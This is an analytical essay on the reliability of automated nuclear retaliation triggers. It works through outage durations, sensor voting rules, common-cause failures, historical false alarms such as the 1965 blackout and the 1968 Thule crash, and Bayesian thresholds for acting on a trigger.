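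A solar storm caused a much longer disruption in May 1967. The American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) reports that on 23 May the radars at all three American warning sites, including one in England, appeared to be jammed. The United States regarded jamming them as an act of war, and commanders put additional forces on "ready to launch" status. Air Force solar forecasters then told the command post about a huge flare. The Sun was the likely cause, because all three radars were in sunlight and the interference faded as the Sun's radio emissions did.

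Delores Knipp, who led the study behind this account, told CBS News that an earlier burst from the Sun had severely degraded the radio links between Strategic Air Command and its aircraft. The same event had therefore made the radars seem to be under attack and weakened communications with the bombers. A geomagnetic storm began about 40 hours after the flare and disrupted American radio communications for almost a week.

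The study argues that the forecasters' information reached commanders in time to stop a military response. Several retired officers who had worked in the Air Force's weather service helped write it, so they were not neutral about the service's value. But the evidence that the radars were disrupted and forces went on higher alert does not depend on how close the United States came to war.

On 23 October 2010, a launch control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force, for nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). Investigators later blamed a badly installed circuit card. An Air Force spokesman said the public had never been in danger, which is believable because an American missile that loses contact with its crew stays in its silo.

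Several outages can also happen close together without a common attacker. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series between 11 and 17 November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. On 17 November, Apple and Marriott had problems, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network it uses for classified messages.

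The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link between the failures or of a cyberattack. Several failures had ordinary explanations, such as a defect in an earlier network fix at Microsoft and an internal update at Apple. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the National Security Agency's systems had not come back up properly after staff patched a newly discovered security flaw. But the following week an anonymous source told the Associated Press that someone had broken into an unclassified CIA system. Investigators needed people and time to separate that attack from the accidents around it.

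Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention no effect on nuclear command, so the episode is evidence about outages in general, not about launch systems. The patching is still a warning for designers, because staff who expect an attack hurry to secure their networks, and that work can cause outages just when others are most inclined to read them as hostile. In a conventional war, damage to command posts and cables would cause further outages.

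### Choosing the waiting time

A rule with a silence condition must specify how long to wait, *t*, before treating a loss of communications as evidence that leaders are dead. If *t* is short, ordinary outages can meet the condition. If it is long, an attacker has time to destroy the forces that were supposed to retaliate.

A simple model shows how much protection waiting provides. Suppose that outages last ten minutes on average and that a fault is equally likely to end in any given minute, however long it has already lasted. The share of outages longer than *t* minutes is then

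*P* = e^(−*t*/10)

This is an exponential distribution, and it falls quickly. But it describes only the kind of fault that a technician fixes by restarting something. A more realistic model adds a small number of serious failures, such as storms, floods and coups. If nine outages in ten are brief ones of the first kind and one in ten is serious, with an average length of ten hours, the share becomes

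*P* = 0.9 × e^(−*t*/10) + 0.1 × e^(−*t*/600)

The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two columns below would appear for any similar choice.

| Waiting time | Outages that last longer, if all are brief | Outages that last longer, if one in ten is serious |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 61% | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 43% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 14% |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 9% |
| 4 hours | Practically none | 7% |
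| 1 day | Practically none | 0.9% |

With four outages a year and a system that is always switched on, a one-hour time limit would wrongly expire about once a century in the first model and about once every three years in the second. Extending the limit to four hours would barely help in the second model, because almost all the outages that last more than an hour are serious ones, which take many hours to end.

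The historical cases look more like the second model. The 1961 outage lasted four minutes and the Wyoming outage 45, but the aviation failure lasted over four hours, Gorbachev's isolation three days, and the 1967 radio disruption almost a week. These cases involved different kinds of link, and only notable failures enter the record, so nobody could estimate a distribution of durations from them. But they show that an outage can outlast any limit a planner would accept.

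The waiting time a planner can allow depends on the weapons. Carter gives a flight time of about ten minutes for a missile from a submarine near the American coast and 30 minutes for one from the Soviet Union. Warheads from submarines would explode some 10 to 20 minutes before the more accurate ones reached the silos. If the first warheads killed the leaders, a system meant to launch the silo-based missiles before they were destroyed would have to finish waiting and deliver its order within that gap. The waiting time could hardly exceed ten minutes, and in the second model 43 percent of all outages last longer than that. With so short a wait, silence adds little evidence that the leaders are dead, and the trigger condition depends almost entirely on the evidence of explosions.

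Designers can set the timer to start only after sensors confirm an explosion, so that an outage without an explosion has no effect. But explosions damage communications, so an outage that follows one is more likely to be long.

Submarines and mobile missiles allow far more time, because an attacker cannot easily find them. The command system then sets the limit, because its batteries run down and its aircraft need fuel. A country with such forces could wait a day and exclude nearly all the outages in the table. It would also have less need for an automated system, since surviving officials could use that day to work out who was in charge.

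Military warning systems already make this trade between speed and accuracy. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which took over Strategic Air Command's role in commanding American nuclear forces. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports". The instruction sets stricter standards for attacks on North America. It also says that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never reduce it to zero. False reports under this instruction go to people at a command centre, who can still reject them.

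### Whether nuclear links are more reliable

One objection to many of these examples is that nuclear forces do not depend on the systems that run airlines and banks. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, telling Congress in 2019 that he had not lost connectivity with the nuclear force once in 27 months. He asked whether anyone could imagine another electronic system with such a record. Strategic Command also continued to operate in March 2019, when floodwater covered about a third of Offutt Air Force Base, where it has its headquarters.

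Much of this reliability comes from duplication. According to the 2011 instruction, the warning system sends the same report over a fast path for everyday use and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and a computer at the receiving end discards the second copy. Each link can therefore be less reliable than the system as a whole. Hayes reports that another Strategic Command instruction rates the radio connection between airborne command posts and missile silos as fully satisfactory at 99 percent connectivity and unacceptable below 96 percent. If three links are each down 1 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three are down together one-millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. This estimate is far too low when the failures are related, as they were in 1961.

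Hyten's record of 27 months without a complete loss of contact is too short to support a very low failure rate. If such losses happen at random *r* times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in 27 months is e^(−2.25*r*), which is still 5 percent when *r* is 1.3. At the usual level of statistical confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a little over one loss a year. Twenty years without a loss would lower the highest compatible rate to about one every seven years, and Strategic Command may well have such a record in its classified files.

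Hyten was also describing a commander's contact with the forces in peacetime, whereas a dead man's switch depends on contact between political leaders and a machine during a nuclear attack. Hayes argues that the military's methods of calculation may overstate how reliable command links would be in wartime. Hyten was uneasy too. He told Congress that he "really can't effectively explain" the system's performance, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier out of many different pathways. A reliable network that nobody fully understands may be good enough for a system that launches only on a positive order, but a designer who wants to treat silence as proof that the leaders are dead needs to know every way the network can fall silent.

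## Combining indicators, and why they can fail together

A flash, a tremor and a loss of contact with the capital can each have causes other than a nuclear attack, but few of those causes produce all three. Earthquakes produce no flash, lightning produces no tremor, and a technician's mistake can cut off contact with the capital without producing either. A designer can therefore rule out most false signals by requiring several different indicators at once.

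Engineers have relied on this kind of cross-checking since the 1950s. Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. His 1956 solution was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the majority answer.

### Three voting rules

A retaliation system might have a flash detector, a seismometer and a pressure sensor, each of which reports either an explosion or nothing. One report of an explosion meets the system's condition if the rule is *any one suffices*, while *two out of three* requires at least two such reports and *all must agree* requires three.

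The strict rule triggers falsely only when all three sensors give false readings at once, but a single missing reading blocks it, and a real attack can destroy sensors. Suppose an attack has a 20 percent chance of disabling each sensor before it can report. The chance that all three report is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, so the strict rule misses 49 percent of attacks. A rule that requires two of the three sensors misses 10 percent, and a rule that requires only one misses 0.8 percent.

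Those figures assume that an attack disables each sensor independently, which is optimistic when one warhead can destroy everything at a site. If half of each sensor's risk came from blasts that disabled all three, even the loosest rule would miss about 10 percent of attacks.

Undamaged sensors also disagree. Ashton Carter wrote in 1987 that in the American warning system "conflicting sensor data are not an aberration, but the norm", according to Hayes (2018) in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. Carter argued that the sensors were too imprecise, and too loosely calibrated against one another, to be likely to agree. When sensors conflict, a program that requires them all to agree does nothing, whereas officers can discuss the conflicting readings.

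### The arithmetic of coincidence

Suppose each indicator is falsely on with probability 0.001 on a given day. The chance that all three are falsely on that day is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, but only if the indicators are independent, meaning that a false reading on one makes false readings on the others no more likely.

A billion days is about 2.7 million years. Converting the probability into a waiting time also assumes that the system is always armed, that the risk is the same every day, in peace or crisis, and that three false readings count as simultaneous whenever they fall on the same day.

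The independence assumption matters most. Suppose that 1 percent of each indicator's false readings come from a cause that switches on all three, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. That cause then occurs with probability 0.001 × 0.01 on a given day, or one in 100,000, which is about once in 270 years. Separate faults coincide too rarely to change this result much. The small proportion of shared faults makes false activation 10,000 times more frequent than it would be if the indicators failed independently.

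| Rule | False activation, independent faults | False activation, 1% of faults shared | Attacks missed, if each sensor has a separate 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | Once in 11 months | Once in 11 months | 0.8% |
| Two out of three | Once in 910 years | Once in 210 years | 10% |
| All must agree | Once in 2.7 million years | Once in 270 years | 49% |

If the indicators' faults are independent, a rule requiring two of three indicators is 3,000 times as likely to activate falsely as a rule requiring all three. If 1 percent of faults are shared, it is only about 1.3 times as likely, and requiring all three still misses nearly five times as many attacks. A designer who accounts for shared causes therefore has little reason to require all three. Requiring all three still gives real protection if shared causes usually affect only two indicators.

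The choice of indicators matters more than their number, because adding a fourth does not help if whatever falsely triggers the other three also triggers it. If the fourth is immune to that cause and has the same rate of false readings, the expected time between false activations when all indicators must agree rises from 270 years to about 270,000.

A designer could also require the three readings to fall within the same hour. This raises the figure for independent faults to more than 500 million years, but it gives little protection against shared causes, which tend to affect all the indicators at once.

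The 1 percent figure is invented, and the true proportion would be hard to measure. If the shared cause occurred once in 270 years, operators would have an 83 percent chance of running the system for 50 years without seeing it.

### How supposedly independent parts fail

Aviation engineers have also wrongly assumed that systems would fail independently, despite having much more operating experience than any nuclear command. On 24 June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. Downer reports that the industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, each of which had its own pumps and fluid. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its guidance computer shut down because a number was too large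 for it to handle. The backup, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason.

Indicators thought to be independent could share a cause if their sensors share the same surroundings, stand too close together or run the same faulty program. People who wrongly believe that indicators are independent can also misread a coincidence, as happened at Strategic Air Command in 1961 when duplicate lines failed together.

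Some events produce several indicators even when every sensor is working correctly. An exploding ammunition depot sends out both ground shock and a pressure wave, and the accidental explosion of a country's own nuclear weapon would produce every indicator the system was designed to detect. Voting filters out faulty sensors and events that mimic only one indicator, but it can't prevent false activation when three sensors correctly detect an explosion that was not an attack.

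### The blackout of November 1965

On the evening of 9 November 1965, a blackout spread across Ontario and the north-eastern United States, leaving about 30 million people without power. The Bomb Alarm System should have shown a yellow light for any sensor that had lost power or contact, but because of circuit errors, two alarms from different cities showed red, the signal for a nuclear explosion.

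Together, the red lights and the power failure looked like the effects of a nuclear attack. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, although the military apparently did not. Chiles puts the two alarms in Arizona and South Carolina, far outside the blackout, but other accounts imply that they were inside it.

A trigger condition that required two explosions would have been met, because the alarm falsely reported two. A silence condition would have prevented activation because the blackout did not reach Washington, but a wider blackout might have met that condition too. The alarm's engineers had designed the red signal so that a power loss could not produce it, but the design failed in practice. Requiring red from two of the three sensors around each city would have given some protection, since a fault in one sensor's circuit could not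 then have raised the alarm on its own.

### The crash near Thule in January 1968

The American radar at Thule, in Greenland, would have been among the first to detect Soviet missiles flying over the Arctic, so an attacker might have wanted to destroy it first. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling above the base, on a mission code-named Hard Head. As *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) explains, the crew could check whether a communications blackout was caused by a technical problem or nuclear war. A bomber near Thule had made that check during the 1961 outage.

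Commanders in the United States could check on the base through its direct communications, the bomb alarm sensors around it, and the bomber. These used different equipment, and an ordinary telephone or radio fault was unlikely to affect all three.

Few civilian officials knew that American bombers carrying nuclear weapons were flying near Thule. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed cutting the airborne alert flights in 1966, and doc.surf's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash* reports that Strategic Air Command continued the Thule monitor flights without telling the civilian authorities. The map of alert routes that the president had approved showed no flight near the base. Officials in Washington trying to explain an explosion there would have had no reason to suspect an American bomb.

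On 21 January 1968 the bomber on this mission was a B-52 from Plattsburgh, New York, carrying seven men and four thermonuclear bombs. USAF Nuclear Safety (1970), an Air Force magazine, traces its loss to an attempt to warm a cold cabin. The relief copilot turned the heating to an emergency setting that drew in very hot air, and a crew member soon smelled burning rubber. The navigator searched the lower compartment twice and found the fire on the second search, after moving a metal box.

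The pilot reported the fire to a ground station and asked to make an emergency landing at Thule. The crew could not put out the fire and bailed out. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice 7.5 miles away, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Six of the seven men survived. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but there was no nuclear explosion.

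Political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a slightly different crash could have looked like the start of a war. If the bomber had hit the base, the crash could have cut off the radar's communications and the bomber's radio at the same moment. If one of the bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, the bomb alarm would have turned red. All three signals would then have matched what commanders expected to see in a Soviet attack on the radar.

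The likelihood of this depended mainly on the bombs' design. The Air Force magazine says the design ruled out a nuclear explosion. Critics reply that engineers at the time could not guarantee that a bomb was "one-point safe", meaning that it would produce no nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive went off at a single point. None of the four bombs in the crash produced a nuclear explosion, but four cases are too few to rule out a small risk.

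Commanders would also have had the crew's report of a fire, which offered an innocent explanation, although a sudden break-up in the air would have left the crew no time to report anything. The warning radars in Alaska and England would have shown no missiles. A single explosion in Greenland would not have met a trigger condition that required several on home territory, so Sagan's case is most worrying for a rule that requires only one explosion.

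In a less cautious version of the story, the bomb alarm did go off. In an account posted on a Cold War history website in 2002, Wentworth recalls what a late friend, Gary Moore, had said about working in the base's submarine cable building. By this account, the bomber hit the alarm's cable, the system falsely reported a nuclear explosion, and Strategic Air Command went on heightened alert until communications returned.

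The story is second-hand, unsupported by any official record, and fits poorly with the known facts. The aircraft came down miles from the base, and a cut cable should have produced a yellow light, not a red one. The story also includes an unexplained seventh body and a passenger on a joyride, whereas the official accounts record seven crew, including an extra pilot, and one death. The 1965 faults mean that a false red light was possible, but this anecdote is too weak to show that there was one at Thule.

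The Air Force removed this particular hazard quickly. *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004) reports that Strategic Air Command ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft the day after the crash. The Thule monitor flights continued without nuclear weapons, and by the end of 1969 their route avoided Greenland's airspace.

### Dual phenomenology

American missile warning uses a rule called *dual phenomenology*, which calls for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. In practice, infrared satellites provide the first detection and ground radars provide the later one. Solar glare can cause a false detection by an infrared sensor, but it leaves no radar echo. Infrared sensing can also help identify a false radar alarm, such as the one the rising Moon once set off on an early long-range radar, because the Moon has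 no rocket exhaust to detect.

Two satellites watching the same launch from different angles can locate it more accurately, but they do not satisfy this rule because both rely on infrared. The US Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses makes this distinction. It also rates each type of sensor by how much of the threat area it covers, and green means 75 percent or more. Two systems rated green for the same area could therefore overlap on as little as half of it, and outside that overlap neither could confirm what the other had seen.

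The rule worked during a false alarm in 1979, when the warning centre contacted the radar sites and learned that they had detected no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The same account adds that the situation would have been much more serious if communications had been down or the radars had happened to detect unrelated launches.

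On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile coming from Cuba. Operators had been running a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite came into view. Overlapping radars should have shown that the report was false, but they were not working, and nobody had warned Moorestown about the satellite. The alarm ended when no explosion occurred in Florida at the predicted time.

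A crisis can also lead commanders to relax their checks deliberately. In peacetime, the Strategic Command instruction requires operators who report regional missile launches to take two separate actions before releasing a message. In a crisis or war, the site commander can reduce this to one. Speed is a good reason to drop the second action, but dropping it makes an accidental report more likely when people are readiest to believe one.

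A system that waited for detonations could apply the same principle by requiring a flash and a ground shock from the same place. This would rule out lightning and ordinary earthquakes more reliably than two flash detectors could, but it would not rule out an accidental nuclear explosion, which would produce both signals.

### Whether redundancy can make a system less safe

Sagan draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and whose processes run too fast for people to intervene. Extra parts add interactions, so a backup can create a failure that would not otherwise exist. For example, Strategic Air Command added the Thule bomber to check on the radar, but the bomber brought four nuclear weapons close to the radar's communications.

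In a later paper about guards at nuclear sites, Sagan gave three reasons why more protection may produce less security. An added guard may introduce a failure that causes the whole system to fail, guards may become careless because they expect others to catch a problem, and managers may take greater risks because they feel better protected. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) extends this argument. In a retaliation system, the team setting the seismic threshold might accept more false readings because it expects the flash detector to catch them, while the flash team relies on the seismometers in the same way. A government reassured by the figure of 2.7 million years might also leave the system armed for longer.

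*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation of a simple security system and found support for two. Because the simulation modeled guards, it cannot show how often sensors would fail, but it suggests that Sagan's argument rests on more than anecdotes.

High-reliability theorists, who studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, disagree with Sagan's pessimism. They found that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents, and they consider redundancy one of the main reasons. In Sagan's summary, quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), the theorists do not assume that people are perfectly rational. They believe a well-designed organisation can compensate for its members' mistakes. Hayes sets out how this view applies to American nuclear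 command, with emphasis on committed leaders, duplicate sensors, constant training and enough time to recover from near misses.

The nuclear record partly supports this reply, since none of the American false alarms led to a launch. Sagan accepts that the military performed with "more success than we should have reasonably expected", as quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. But much of that success depended on people who could question a reading and organisations that could learn from daily practice. A machine that acts as soon as three sensors agree removes the recovery time that the theory relies on.

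Leveson, Dulac and colleagues think that the two schools have talked past each other by failing to separate reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it does not cause harm. Three sensors that correctly report an accidental explosion are all reliable, but the system is unsafe if their reports trigger a nuclear strike. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson also argue that the findings about high-reliability organisations apply only to a limited extent to complex, high-risk systems.

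Designers have a more practical answer to Sagan, which is to find the shared causes of failure and remove them. The Bomb Alarm System did this with separate control centres, which in the western United States were in Helena, Salt Lake City and Tulsa, according to Computers Are Bad. Backups can also break unnoticed while idle. Operators could check for this by remotely firing small flash lamps inside a sensor and confirming that the alarm arrived. The newer missile-warning network that Hayes describes has relay stations in Colorado, England and Guam, and more than one site can process its data.

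Separating the sensors is worth the expense. In the model above, reducing the shared faults from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would lengthen the average wait for a false activation under the unanimity rule from 270 years to about 27,000. That figure covers only the sensors, however, and a computer must still count their votes. Downer quotes an acknowledgement, in a report to American aviation regulators, that some mechanisms of this kind "just have to work correctly". Duplicating the counter would require another device to choose between the copies. If the counter had a one-in-a-million chance each day of wrongly reporting agreement, it would do so about once in 2,700 years, far more often than the well-separated sensors would.

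Sensors that share no equipment can still raise a false alarm together, because they measure the same event. Two seismometers 500 km apart, with different power supplies and software, will both record an exploding ammunition depot, so their agreement doesn't show that the explosion was nuclear.

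## Base rates, error costs and the trigger threshold

Separating the sensors makes false triggers rarer. But how far a trigger can be trusted also depends on the *base rate*, which is how often decapitating nuclear attacks happen. If such attacks are much rarer than false triggers, most triggers will be false, even in a system that detects nearly every attack.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability of an attack. The calculation starts with the probability before the evidence arrived, then adjusts it according to how much more likely that evidence is if an attack is under way than if it is not.

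A hypothetical country suffers a decapitating attack once in 1,000 years on average. Its system is always switched on, detects 90 percent of such attacks and triggers falsely once in 100 years. Over 100,000 years, the system would detect 90 of 100 attacks and trigger falsely 1,000 times. Only 90 of the 1,090 triggers would follow real attacks, so when the system triggers, the chance of a real attack is about 8 percent.

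The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the trigger = odds before the trigger × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a trigger is if an attack has occurred than if it has not. In any one year, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. The odds of an attack before the trigger are 1 to 999, so the odds afterwards are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, which is again 8 percent. The trigger is strong evidence, but an attack was so unlikely beforehand that it remains unlikely.

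A government might reasonably want to be 99 percent sure that an attack was real before it launched, which would require at least 99 real triggers for every false one. Since the system detects a real attack about once in 1,100 years, it could trigger falsely no more than once in about 110,000 years, far longer than anyone could test it. Better detection would hardly help, because a system that detected every attack but still triggered falsely once a century would raise the probability that a trigger was real only from 8 percent to 9.

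### A base rate that nobody knows

The figure of once in 1,000 years is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Average time between decapitating attacks | Chance that a trigger is real, with one false trigger in 100 years | Longest acceptable rate of false triggers, for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 47% | One in 11,000 years |
| 1,000 years | 8% | One in 110,000 years |
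| 10,000 years | 0.9% | One in 1.1 million years |
| 100,000 years | 0.09% | One in 11 million years |

The historical record is consistent with all of these rows. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, calculate that 37 years without a mistaken nuclear war between the United States and Russia are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to 8 percent a year. The same calculation for the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power gives an upper limit of just under 4 percent a year, or one attack in about 26 years. It gives no lower limit, and it assumes that the risk was the same in 1962 as in 1995.

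Expert judgement narrows the range a little. Barrett and colleagues cite the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate that deterrence between the two countries has about a 1 percent chance of failing each year, from all causes. Only some of those failures would be decapitating attacks on a particular country, so the top row of the table is probably too pessimistic. There is no comparable estimate for choosing among the other three rows.

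The base rate also changes with politics. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, once allowed for this crudely. According to Blair, quoted in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), it in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as infrared satellites or ground radars, and positive indications from any two of the three justified a high-confidence warning. If intelligence already pointed to an attack during a tense month, one faulty sensor could therefore have been enough to justify such a warning. Bayes' rule does support taking more notice of an alarm when war is more likely, but only in proportion to how much more likely it is, and nobody can calibrate an intelligence estimate of an unprecedented attack the way engineers calibrate a radar.

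### The threshold for acting

Whether 99 percent is the right standard depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, C_false the cost of a false activation and C_missed the cost of a missed one. Acting is a mistake only if there was no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Holding back is a mistake only if there was one, so its expected cost is *p* × C_missed. Acting is the less costly choice when

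(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_missed

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a false activation and a missed activation are equally bad, the system should act whenever an attack is more likely than not. Setting the threshold at 99 percent means judging a false activation to be 99 times as bad as a missed one. In the running example, where 8 percent of triggers are real, launching makes sense only if a missed activation is more than 11 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

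During the Cold War, Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985) applied this kind of reasoning to real policies in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*. They compared four ways for the United States to respond to a missile attack, including launching only after impact, and made the choice depend partly on how reliable the warning information was.

### What a missed retaliation costs

C_false covers a nuclear strike on a country that had not attacked, and probably a nuclear reply. C_missed is much harder to describe, because it should include only the harm that retaliation would have prevented. Deaths from the enemy's first strike do not count, since retaliation cannot undo them.

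Critics of automatic retaliation conclude that C_missed is small because deterrence has already failed once the attack has happened. A return strike might destroy some unfired weapons or persuade the enemy to stop, but it would also kill millions of people who had no part in the decision and could provoke further strikes on the survivors. If C_missed is close to zero, the threshold is close to 100 percent. If retaliation would do more harm than good, the system should never launch.

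Defenders reply that this assesses the harm too late, because a country that would not retaliate is a more tempting target and so faces a higher risk of attack in the first place. An analysis from the Hudson Institute describes a lasting tension of this kind in nuclear command, where measures against accidents can affect the risk of deliberate use, and vice versa. Defenders therefore think a government should evaluate the whole policy rather than the single launch.

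That can be done roughly. Suppose the system lowers the yearly rate of decapitating attacks from *a*₀ to *a*₁ and activates falsely *f* times a year. If a prevented attack and a false activation are about equally catastrophic, the system does more good than harm only if

*a*₀ − *a*₁ > *f*

In the running example, the system would start ten wars in 1,000 years and prevent only one, even if it deterred every attack. To prevent more wars than it starts, it would need fewer than one false activation in 1,000 years, or fewer than one in 2,000 years if it deterred only half of the attacks.

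This is much less demanding than one in 110,000 years. The two figures differ because a deterred attack never produces a trigger, so the Bayesian calculation does not count it as a benefit of the system. The better the system deters, the lower the base rate falls and the larger the share of triggers that are false, until with perfect deterrence every trigger is false. Defenders can fairly say that a high share of false triggers does not prove the policy wrong, but they have to accept that any launch will probably be a mistake.

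The policy comparison is the better guide to whether to build such a system, because it counts the benefit of deterrence. It does not justify a loose trigger, however, because a 60 percent chance of losing its cities would give a government nearly as much reason not to attack as a 90 percent chance. Desperate governments might attack at 60 percent but not at 90, and no one has measured how many would.

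### Trading detection against false reports

Hayes analyses a US Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction applies this trade-off to each stage of warning: detecting an event, deciding whether it is a threat and notifying command centres. Operators can adjust the balance at every stage but can never eliminate false reports.

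Background readings sometimes resemble a missile. The instruction mentions aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. A cut-off strict enough to exclude all such readings would also exclude some real launches.

A stricter rule can still be worthwhile. Suppose the designer in the running example tightens the trigger condition so that it detects only 60 percent of attacks but triggers falsely only once in 10,000 years. About 86 percent of activations would then be responses to real attacks, up from 8 percent under the looser rule. The looser rule would be the better choice only if a missed activation were at least 33 times as bad as a false one.

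In the master's thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (US Naval Postgraduate School), Marsh (1985) treats the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks as unavoidable. That holds for a fixed set of sensors, but a new kind of sensor or a longer wait for evidence can reduce both kinds of error.

The right balance between missed attacks and false alarms for a warning system may be wrong for a trigger, because a government cannot cancel a nuclear missile in flight. The instruction for the network that warns troops abroad classes failure to report a missile as a "mission failure", while operators remedy a false report by immediately sending a cancellation message.

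### What the American alarm counts measure

The best public figures on false alarms come from the American missile-warning system between 1977 and 1984. They are easy to misread, because the system had several levels of alarm. Marsh describes them as a series of telephone conferences:

- **Missile display conference:** duty officers at four command posts discuss what the sensors show. Some of these conferences are routine, and others evaluate a possible threat.
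- **Threat assessment conference:** more senior officers join, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because the event still looks threatening.
- **Missile attack conference:** the president joins. Nobody had ever called one when Marsh wrote.

NORAD supplied Marsh with the number of conferences in each year.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Conferences to evaluate possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
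|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17,796** | **999** | **6** |

*Let's go No-LOW*, a 2004 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cites a much more alarming count by the Center for Defense Information of 20,784 "false indications of missile attacks" from 1977 through 1984, of which more than 5 percent needed a second look. One more year of data would bring the total in Marsh's routine column close to that number, and 999 is 5.6 percent of 17,796. The larger number therefore almost certainly counts routine conferences, which "false indications" describes poorly.

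Most of the conferences were minor because officers held one whenever sensors detected a foreign launch. According to *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985), the command posts conferred and NORAD quickly told them whether the missile threatened North America. The launch was usually real but harmless, such as a Soviet test. NORAD also called routine conferences when engineers moved or adjusted a sensor.

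The number of conferences on possible threats rose sixfold in six years, but Marsh does not think the system was getting worse. The sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference.

Even the six threat assessment conferences had different causes. Marsh treats all six as false alarms and writes that in each case the sensor site had no sign of a launch. Other records contradict this for two of them. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a real space object for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. In March 1980, the Soviet Union did launch missiles from the Kuril Islands area, and the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according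 to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, written the next day by the White House aide William Odom (1980). Operator errors and equipment faults, including a faulty computer chip in 1980, caused others. Marsh's rate of one serious false alarm a year is therefore only a rough guide. Marsh also divides six alarms by six years, although the table covers seven.

Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so no comparable figures exist for recent decades. The workload has probably grown, since Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the American satellite ground station in Colorado, and hundreds in a day during some recent wars.

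### From alarms to mistaken launches

Marsh estimated how often false alarms might start a war under two launch policies. If a president were willing to launch on a report from one kind of sensor, a mistaken war could come after about a year on average, though only if the alarm lasted long enough and the president believed it. If the president waited for both satellites and radars to report an attack, two false alarms would have to overlap. Marsh calculated the chance of a second alarm within 27 minutes of the first as 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, which gives an expected wait of 19,467 years.

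That figure depends on the alarms being independent. If one alarm in 1,000 had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, the wait would fall below 1,000 years.

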